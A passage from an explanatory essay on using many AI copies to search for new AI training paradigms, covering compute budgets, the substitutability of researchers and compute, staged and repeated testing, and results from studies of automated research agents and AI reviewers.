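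Copies that can read every log also learn much more than Zollman's researchers, who see only successes and failures. A copy could inspect the code behind a failed experiment and find that a bug caused the failure. That would correct some misleading results before they spread. But copies of one model may miss the same bugs, so a different model would probably make a better checker.

The biggest difference is that Zollman's researchers always use whichever method currently looks better, while an owner can order a copy to continue with one that looks unpromising. Suppose a researcher starts with no preference, and each test of the better method has a 60 per cent chance of a good result. If the researcher quits as soon as bad results outnumber good ones, the chance of eventually dropping the better method is two in three. If the owner forbids quitting until bad results outnumber good ones by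 eight, that chance falls to about 4 per cent.

This rule requires more testing of methods that really are worse. A method that gives bad results 60 per cent of the time takes an average of 40 tests to rule out, compared with five under the impatient rule. But everyone can see every result immediately without the group rushing to abandon the idea. For a group of copies, this seems better than restricting communication, and it is essentially the remedy Rosenstock and colleagues proposed for human scientists. It works only if the tests fail independently, so the owner should also have some copies test the idea in a different way, in case the usual test has a flaw like Palmer's stain.

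Telling agents to persist with their ideas may not be enough, since agents given different ideas can still converge on the same one. The program that assigns experiments would enforce persistence more reliably if it kept scheduling tests of an unpopular idea even when every copy would choose to work on something else.

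## How many research directions the available computing power can test

Automated researchers need computing power to run, because every word they read or write requires calculation. They also need experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, which in AI research usually means training models. A company might be able to run a million automated researchers and still lack the experiment compute to test most of what they propose. A program that keeps scheduling tests of an unpopular idea has to take the computing power for them from something else.

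### A budget of 10²⁷ operations

Suppose, for illustration, that a company sets aside 10²⁷ operations a year for experiments, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed during training, the experiments would occupy about 80,000 of them all year.

If a million copies share the budget equally, each gets 10²¹ operations a year, roughly enough to train GPT-2. Its successor, GPT-3, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or about 3 × 10²³ operations in total. The whole annual budget is therefore enough for about 3,000 training runs of that size, and a single copy would need 300 years of its share for one run.

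The copies may also have to run on the same chips as the experiments. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and needs about two operations per weight for each token. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second all year then uses about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. If the company has *C* operations in total and runs *N* copies that each use *c*, each copy has *C*/*N* − *c* left for its experiments.

| Copies | Running the copies | Left for experiments | Experiments per copy |
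|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 9.7 × 10²¹ |
| 1 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 million | 6 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 million | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Going from one million copies to three million cuts the computing power each copy has for experiments by a factor of about 20. Running more than 3.3 million copies would leave no computing power for experiments. A model that needs less computing power to run would raise this limit, but with a fixed stock of chips, adding researchers beyond some number would still reduce how much they could test.

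### What past innovations cost to develop

Many important ideas took less computing power to develop than GPT-2 took to train. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where he could, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments that each original paper reported. All the models in the 2017 transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so each of the million copies could repeat that work 25 times a year.

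About half of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap equal to what was used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no operations because they performed the same calculations more efficiently, although testing them could still require a lot of hardware.

The compute used for the rest grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028 if the trend continued, which he says is still only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train the largest models of 2025. The table shows how much the illustrative budget could test.

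| What the company pays for | Operations each | Number in a budget of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| All the experiments in the transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 25 million |
| One training run the size of GPT-2 | about 10²¹ | about 1 million |
| One training run the size of GPT-3 | about 3 × 10²³ | about 3,000 |
| A typical innovation in 2028, on Barnett's trend | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| One of the largest models of 2025 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 10 to 100 |

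Barnett's figures leave out unpublished failed attempts, which would use most of the computing power in a search for ideas that are unlikely to work. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and failures used as much computing power as successes, finding an innovation that needed as little as the transformer would take 4 × 10²² operations, and the budget would still cover 25,000 such innovations. If each attempt needed the amount projected for 2028, the budget would cover only 1,000 attempts, with a 63 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

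The figures also cover only the first experiments. Barnett points out that showing an innovation works in large models often takes much more compute. But the researchers he studied had little reason to save compute, and they might have been able to make the same discoveries with less.

### Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

A company with a million AI researchers and limited hardware would want them to make up for some of the missing hardware, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a shortage of compute as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They think the feedback loop in which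 better AI speeds up research could overcome diminishing returns.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress.

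In the usual formula, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, γ is the weight given to compute, and *r* stands for (σ − 1)/σ:

research effort = [γ*K*ʳ + (1 − γ)*L*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). The table shows how research effort changes when a company adds labour but no compute, assuming the two inputs have equal weight and effort starts at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
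|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | about 320,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Having a million times as many researchers would less than double research effort if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.5, but would multiply it several hundred thousand times with an elasticity of 2.58.

The top and bottom rows are close to the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which both come from the same data. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Not every company existed throughout, so they had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

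When compute is counted in operations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning tests on a scale comparable to the largest current models. This number is each company's research compute divided by its training compute. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace these experiments at all.

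The estimates differ because operations became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an operation falls tenfold, and the largest models grow a hundredfold, so a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. If a company then spends a larger share of its research budget on compute, it seems to be replacing people with compute when we count operations, which became cheaper, but seems unable to do without compute when we count experiments, which became more expensive.

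Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both approaches. The data for counting operations are better. But allowing for the size of the largest models completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if operations were the right measure. The data are also rough. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, so the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong.

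For a mass search, the answer probably depends on the kind of idea being tested. If researchers can judge a new learning method only by comparing it with the best language models, each test needs more computing power as those models grow. But if Byrnes is right that the missing method needs surprisingly little computing power, researchers can run more tests as operations get cheaper. The four companies had far fewer than a million researchers, however, so an elasticity measured from their staff numbers might not hold at that scale.

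### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and there would be enough additional compute to run the copies.

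The researchers guessed that a 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress only 2 to 20 times faster. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for compute.

Under the formula for research effort, if progress is proportional to effort and the inputs have equal weight, 900 times the labour speeds up progress 30-fold at an elasticity of 1 and almost exactly doubles it at 0.5. The researchers' range of guesses therefore fits elasticities from about 0.5 to just under 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. But the sample was only five people, all of whom the interviewers already knew, and Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

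One of the researchers expected a paradigm shift comparable to the transformer within 3 to 10 years. They thought the shift would encourage exploratory work, which abundant labour would greatly speed up. That supports using copies to develop a new paradigm more than using them to find one.

### Getting more out of the same experiments

The interviewees suggested several ways for AI researchers to waste less compute. Copies could watch every experiment continuously and stop the hopeless ones early. If they could stop nine out of ten experiments after a tenth of the planned run, the average experiment would use 19 per cent of the compute of a full run (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1), so the same compute would test about five times as many ideas.

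AI researchers could also avoid experiments that ask the wrong question. Some interviewees counted it as a bug when researchers realise only from an experiment's results that its question was misguided. One thought avoiding such mistakes would save a lot. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing experiments better could matter even more. Others expected smaller gains, because people already choose experiments well and noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past ones.

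Cheaper coding would help small experiments most. In interviews by Epoch AI, AI researchers said they spend more of a project on engineering work, such as coding and debugging, than on forming hypotheses and planning. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time is usually the main cost of a small experiment. If AI copies wrote the code almost for free, a company could run many more small tests before compute became the limit. A large training run would hardly get cheaper, since developers usually find most bugs at smaller scales.

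Smaller tests are also the best answer to Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate. If a test that uses a thousandth of a frontier model's computing power predicts the full-size result, a company can run 1,000 tests with the computing power of one full-size run. But people already rely on small tests, and a constant advantage doesn't change the estimated elasticity. To change it, AI researchers would have to predict large results from small ones better than people do. More efficient training methods wouldn't change it on their own, because they improve the frontier model as much as they improve the tests.

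### Innovations that pay off more at larger scale

Small tests are least useful for ideas whose advantage grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for such ideas in the history of language models. It compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and removed later improvements one by one to measure how much each contributed.

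Most changes to the transformer made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed, and the difference was about the same at every scale tested. Combinations helped less than their separate gains suggested. Going from the LSTM to a modern transformer brought a measured saving of 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains had multiplied.

In scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, they attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers and another 3.7-fold gain to the balance between data and network size that Chinchilla introduced. All the other changes they included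 together add a factor of about 2.6.

The gains multiply to a total of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for about 10.3 of those doublings, or 88 per cent. If this is right, a few major changes produced most of the progress in pretraining, which supports looking for new paradigms instead of more refinements.

But the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, such results have to be extrapolated about 100,000-fold to reach the models they are meant to explain. The essay's competing explanation for the fast progress is that developers now use much better training data. For example, DistilBERT learned from the outputs of the language model BERT and kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. AI systems also improved in the year before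 the essay even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data. If copies can improve data with little compute, a shortage of compute may hold them back less.

The essay nevertheless predicts that compute will be a serious bottleneck. Some ideas might bring large gains without more training compute, but the essay argues that these are probably hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them. That inference is reasonable if researchers have already looked in the right places, but the argument for a mass search is that they haven't.

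The transformer is a more encouraging case than the 88 per cent figure might suggest. Its advantage grew with scale but was already several-fold in very small models, and researchers developed the transformer with only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Other ideas may need large models to work. According to the essay, tuning on people's ratings and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even make small models worse while improving large ones.

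Such ideas could easily drop out of a search that tests in stages. Suppose the company divides its 10²⁷ operations equally between four rounds:

| Round | Ideas tested | Operations per idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 | The best 10,000 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 3 | The best 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | The best one | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

This method gives every idea a test and the best one a very large training run, but it can eliminate an idea whose advantage appears only at 10²³ operations, because that idea looks ordinary in the first two rounds. If it has a 1 per cent chance of surviving each of those rounds by luck, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a test large enough to show its advantage.

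### Eight workers or one

Experiments with research agents give some idea of how to divide computing power between parallel workers. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system from Meta on 30 machine-learning competitions that people had already entered. Each worker is an AI agent with its own graphics chip. A central program stores every solution with its score. When a worker is free, the program gives it one of the better solutions to improve or two to combine, without waiting for the others to finish.

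The scores below are percentile ranks against the human entrants, so 76 means doing better than about 76 per cent of them.

| Setup | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four workers sharing solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers sharing solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight workers starting afresh each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
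| Eight workers sharing solutions, newer model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Eight workers use eight times as much compute per hour as one, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared the two setups at equal compute. The eight workers started slightly behind because they used the first few chip-hours to build up a variety of solutions. They led by 3.1 points after 24 chip-hours and by 7.5 after 144. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the 3.1-point lead could be chance, but its growth suggests that a wider search avoids some dead ends.

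Sharing solutions was essential. Eight workers who started each attempt from scratch improved quickly at first, but they levelled off at about the score that one worker eventually reached alone. Most of the value in these competitions came from building on earlier solutions. Sharing might matter less in a search for different paradigms, which needs attempts that don't all build on the same solution.

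Doubling the workers from four to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours, whereas a newer model added 7 to 12 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of *N* workers after *t* hours:

score = 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 78 for eight workers after 72 hours, close to the measured score. It gives 89 for 1,000 workers and 94 for a million. A formula fitted to eight workers can't be relied on for a million, but it shows how quickly returns fall when many agents work on a problem with a known score.

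### When to try more directions

A company also has to decide how many directions to try and how much to spend on each. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, September 2026) analyzes this choice and presents a research agent from Google. The agent keeps a list of ideas, whereas many other agents repeatedly edit their best program. It groups similar ideas, estimates which groups are most promising, and decides for each parallel worker whether to pursue a leading idea or try a less explored one.

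Suppose there are *K* different directions, of which *G* are good, and nobody can tell in advance which. Choi and colleagues show that to find at least one good direction with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to try

(*K*/*G*) × ln(1/δ)

directions. If one in 20 is good, trying 14 gives an even chance, 46 gives 90 per cent and 60 gives 95 per cent. Broad coverage therefore matters most when there are many directions and few good ones. When most directions are about equally good, it makes more sense to pick one and refine it.

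The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. On five tasks that involved making programs faster, AIM averaged 67.0 points. The best competing system that also managed ideas scored 65.4, and the best that edited programs directly scored 63.3. On five longer tasks, such as building a model that predicts video, AIM averaged 55.8 and the best competing system averaged 50.9. These leads are modest, and each result is the average of only three runs.

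AIM clearly lost on one task, choosing training data to help a language model follow instructions. It scored 61.8, while AdaEvolve, which refines its best program directly, scored 82.7. Choi and colleagues suspect that success depended mostly on adjusting the details of one recipe, such as its keyword filters and length limits. If so, trying very different recipes would have used up tests that could have improved the best one.

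Within that task, though, exploring sometimes worked better than refining the best idea. In the third round, one worker refined the best idea so far, which had scored 0.377, and the refined version scored 0.119. Another worker tried an idea that AIM had ranked fifth out of six in its group, and it matched the best score of 0.377.

There are many possible directions for a new paradigm and probably very few good ones, which seems to favour testing as many as possible. If one in 1,000 is good, testing 3,000 gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one good one. The illustrative budget is enough for about 3,000 runs the size of GPT-3, but that allows only one run for each direction. Choi and colleagues accept that some ideas need a lot of refinement before anyone can judge them, as diffusion models did. The table shows how quickly coverage shrinks when each direction gets more runs.

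| Size of each run | Runs per direction | Directions tried | Chance of trying a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 3,000 | 95% |
| GPT-3 | 10 | 300 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 100 | 30 | 3% |
| GPT-2 | 100 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |

With runs the size of GPT-2, the company can test 10,000 directions 100 times each. At the size of GPT-3, compute is already the limit, so running more copies wouldn't improve the odds, but better guesses about which directions to test would. If the copies could rule out nine tenths of the directions without losing any good ones, one in 100 of the rest would be good. Testing 300 of those, with ten runs each, would again give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one good direction.

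## How to tell a promising new approach from a failed one

A company with a million automated researchers could give most of their ideas only a small, quick test. Quick tests are sometimes wrong, and when good ideas are rare, most of the ideas that pass will be bad.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 research directions are good, and a test passes 80 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. It passes 8 good directions and about 500 bad ones. Only about 1.6 per cent of the directions that pass are good, even though the test classifies about 95 per cent of all the directions correctly.

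A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, because each test a direction passed would then multiply the odds that it is good by 0.8/0.05, or 16.

| Tests passed | Good directions left | Bad directions left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| One | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Two | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
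| Three | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

The second and third tests add only about 540 runs to the first 10,000, so a company could make them much larger and more careful. But about half of the good directions fail at least one of the three tests.

Mathematicians can largely avoid this problem when a computer checks their proofs, because the checker accepts almost no wrong ones, but no such checker exists for new ways to train AI.

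### When two tests share a flaw

Two tests are often less independent than they look. Suppose half of the 500 bad directions that passed the first test did so because some of the benchmark's questions had leaked into the training data. If the second test uses the same benchmark, those 250 pass again, along with about 12 of the others. Only 2.4 per cent of the directions that pass both tests are good, instead of the 20 per cent there would be if the tests were independent.

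A flaw shared by both tests can also hide a good idea. If both use models too small to benefit from the idea, it will fail both tests. The reverse happened at Anthropic, where a method that did well on small models brought no clear gain in the company's production system. More tests on small models wouldn't have revealed that. The second test should therefore differ from the first in as many ways as possible, including its data, code and model size.

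### Why new paradigms do badly in tests

A refinement is fairly easy to test because a researcher can change one part of the recipe and leave the rest alone. A new paradigm changes so much that a fair comparison is hard to define.

A new approach also has to compete with a method that thousands of people have spent years improving. Suppose a new method is inherently twice as efficient as the old one, but researchers have already found 20 refinements to the old method that each made it 10 per cent more efficient. Together, these refinements make the old method 6.7 times as efficient as it was at first, so the new one looks less than a third as efficient.

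Nobody yet knows the right settings for a new method. If it has five settings with three plausible values each, there are 243 combinations. If only one works, a researcher who tries ten has a 4 per cent chance of finding it. The available tools may also suit the old method better. A method that needs a tenth of the operations will still take twice as long if its unoptimised code runs at a twentieth of the speed.

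Finally, the usual measures may miss what a new method does well. Ho and colleagues' 2020 diffusion model made excellent pictures but did worse than rival models on likelihood, a standard measure of how much probability a model assigns to real data. Anyone who compared only likelihoods would have rejected it. Similarly, a test given only at release would miss the benefit of a model that could keep learning afterward.

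The 80 per cent detection rate in the first example is therefore probably too high for new paradigms. If each test detected only 20 per cent of the good approaches, three tests in a row would usually reject all ten.

### Successive halving and the slow starter

Successive halving is a common way to save compute when there are many candidates:

1. Train every candidate for a short time.
2. Drop the worse half.
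3. Train the remaining candidates for twice as long.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one candidate is left.

Every round takes the same amount of compute, because each trains half as many candidates as the one before, for twice as long. With 1,024 candidates and a first round of one hour each, ten rounds take 10,240 hours. Training every candidate for 512 hours, the time the last two get in the final round, would take about 50 times as much.

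The method works well if the candidates that lead early also lead later. The table shows a case where they don't, with invented scores for four candidates.

| Candidate | Score after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 56 | 60 |
| B | 46 | 58 | 64 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 48 |
| D | 20 | 35 | 85 |

The first round eliminates C and D, and B then beats A 58 to 56. D had the lowest score in the first round, but it would have won easily after eight hours.

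One remedy is to consider both a candidate's score and how fast it improves. D gained 15 points in its second hour, more than any other candidate, but nobody would know this unless every candidate ran for two hours. Some good ideas may also show no early improvement, such as those that work only at large scale. To protect against this, a company could give a full-length run to a few eliminated candidates chosen at random. This would occasionally catch a good idea that improves late, and would also show how often the early scores were misleading.

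### Twenty-one advances from 5,000 ideas

DeepScientist is an AI system that generates research ideas, chooses some to test, and writes the code for the experiments. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave it three published methods to beat. One identified which agent had caused a team of AI agents to fail, one sped up text generation by language models, and one detected AI-written text.

A language model scored every idea for its usefulness, its quality and how much the system might learn by trying it. The system then tested the ideas with the highest combined scores. An idea counted as an advance if it beat the best method so far, and three human experts checked the results.

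| Task | Ideas generated | Ideas tested | Advances | Advances per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining agent failures | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Detecting AI text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Faster text generation | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
| All three | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% |

The project used over 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly 950 for each advance. Testing every idea would have taken more than 100,000.

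Choosing ideas carefully seems to have mattered. Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, and the success rate was effectively zero. At the rates in the table, 300 tests would have produced about eight advances.

The tests probably missed some good ideas. When experts examined 300 of the failures, they found that about 60 per cent had ended early because of implementation errors. If that holds for all the failures, about 650 ideas were never properly tested. The other 450 or so produced 21 advances, and the same rate among the 650 would have produced about 30 more. That estimate may be too high, since the ideas that were hardest to program may also have been worse. Still, better coding might have more than doubled the number of advances from the same ideas.

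The tasks suited a mass search because each had a clear score and experiments usually took only hours. Weng and colleagues call the approach impractical for now in expensive work such as pretraining. The gains varied greatly. The best new method for explaining failures nearly tripled accuracy on one test, from 16.67 to 47.46 per cent, while the best one for generating text was only 1.9 per cent faster.

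### A paper that passed peer review

When a result has no obvious score, researchers usually rely on other experts' opinions. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, goes from an idea to a finished paper without human help. Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, 2026). The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

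One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

This was a milestone for automation but a weak test of research quality. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and at that rate three average papers have a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. People had also picked the three papers from a larger set the system produced. The team's own researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent of submissions.

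The AI Scientist also prunes its ideas more severely than successive halving does. Its experiments go through four stages, and each run lasts an hour at most. After each stage a language model picks one version to continue from, so an idea that is slow to show good results would have little chance.

### Two research questions and two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a more demanding test. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

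One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and adjust them by changing the model's weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, such as medical records. The agent had to design a way to detect when such a model became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the right answers, and explain why its method depended on something specific to this kind of model.

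Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments on graphics chips, and web access. The reviewers rejected both papers.

| Reviewers' score | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
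| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents handled all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but the agents made mistakes in deciding which hypotheses to keep.

The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours, the first had produced some encouraging results, and the agent ignored the other two. The alarm agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no alarm of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

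A small test can't show that a new approach has failed. Suppose an agent thinks an idea has an even chance of being good. If the idea fails a test that passes 80 per cent of good ideas and 5 per cent of bad ones, the chance falls to 17 per cent. But if the test passes only 30 per cent of good ideas and still 5 per cent of bad ones, the chance falls to 42 per cent, and the agent should run a better test before giving up.

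Both agents could have run better tests, since they finished with more than half of their model budget left. AI reviewers also repeatedly criticised their drafts, often for the same faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent found a real dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, and had little left to develop the best one.

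The team acknowledges several limits. The study covered only two questions and five runs, including two early trials. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. A software fault kept resetting the two main runs, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The team has published the reviews and many of the records so that others can check its interpretation.

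The study is too small to show how often agents make such mistakes, and newer models may make fewer. But if many copies of one model tend to give up after a weak test, adding copies won't correct that. It would help more to let a scheduling program, not the agents, decide when to drop an idea.

### Can AI reviewers find the good ideas?

AI reviewers could read far more results than human experts. Lu and colleagues built one that combines five AI reviews into a verdict. On papers from 2025, it accepted 52 per cent of those that conferences had rejected and rejected 17 per cent of those they had accepted. When a major conference had two groups of people review the same papers, one group accepted 17 per cent of the papers the other had rejected and rejected 52 per cent of those the other had accepted.

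The table applies these rates to the 10,000 directions, treating conference acceptance as if it were the same as being good.

| Test | Good directions passed | Bad directions passed | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test in the first example | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| Human reviewers | 4.8 | about 1,700 | 0.3% |
| AI reviewer | 8.3 | about 5,200 | 0.2% |

Neither kind of review is much use for finding one good idea in a thousand, partly because conference decisions are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite the finding that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Both rates measure agreement with these decisions, so they may understate how well reviewers recognise good research. The AI reviewer could still serve as a cheap first filter, since it halves the number of directions while losing few good ones.

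In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft. Both final papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

There is some evidence that AI judges favour familiar ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose small experiments based on recent papers and rank one another's proposals. The judges tended to prefer obvious follow-ups. Their top choice was less likely than a random pick to be an unobvious experiment that went beyond the original paper. Judges also agreed more with agents from the same company, so a panel of related models may share a flaw. People might have judged the experiments differently, because AI models supplied all the labels, including which experiments were obvious. All but one of those models were among the six being studied.

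### Predicting large results from small ones

Theory could help by predicting how a method will behave at a scale nobody has tested. AI developers already do this for familiar methods by training several small models, fitting a curve to their errors, and extending the curve to larger models.

Suppose the old method's error is *C*^(−0.10) and the new method's is 1.2 × *C*^(−0.13), where *C* is the compute used, as a multiple of the compute in the smallest test. The new method's error is higher in the smallest test but falls faster as compute increases.

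| Compute | Old method's error | New method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The new method does worse than the old one in all three of the smaller tests, but the gap shrinks from 20 per cent to about 5 as the tests get larger. If these trends continue, it should overtake the old one at about 440 times the size of the smallest test. A search that compared trends in this way could keep some slow starters that successive halving would drop.

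The prediction is very sensitive to small errors, though. In this example the exponents differ by 0.03. If the true difference were 0.04, the new method would take the lead at about 95 times the size of the smallest test, and if it were 0.02, at about 9,000 times. A new paradigm also may not follow the same kind of curve as the old one. Researchers would need tests at several sizes to find out, which is feasible for a few hundred directions but not for a million.

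### Can AI predict which ideas will work?

The least wasteful way to deal with a bad idea is to reject it before testing it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can do this. They collected pairs of methods from conference papers and asked a language model which one had done better on a set of benchmarks. At least one method in each test pair appeared after the model's training data ended.

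Ordinary models did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. But a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, with a tool for searching older papers, was right for 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs it scored 64.4 per cent, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9 per cent. It also scored 63.6 per cent on ideas from unpublished projects, though there were only 35 of those. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to models with only 8 billion weights, which would be very cheap to run on a million ideas.

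Even this level of accuracy could help a mass search considerably. If one direction in 1,000 is good, a company that tests 300 at random has a 26 per cent chance of including a good one. Suppose a predictor ranks a good direction above a bad one 77 per cent of the time, and the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of the same width. The top tenth of its ranking would contain about 41 per cent of the good directions. Choosing the 300 from that tenth would raise the company's chance to about 71 per cent. A predictor with an accuracy of 63.6 per cent would raise it to about 48 per cent.

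These figures hold only if the predictor works as well on new paradigms as on published methods, which is doubtful. Both methods in each pair came from the same paper, so they addressed the same problem and somebody had thought them worth reporting. A predictor that learns from past successes may also underrate anything unlike them.

Agents seem to be worse at choosing among their own ideas. Kanke had each agent propose five experiments, forecast their results and rank them, then tried to run them all. The forecasts were better than assuming the average success rate. In 38 per cent of cases, the agent's top-ranked experiment was also the one AI auditors valued most, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But there was no clear evidence that using the agent's ranking was better than taking the experiment it had written down first.

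Agents do better when they can learn from a series of results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight AI research problems. The models and people only designed the experiments, and the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score.

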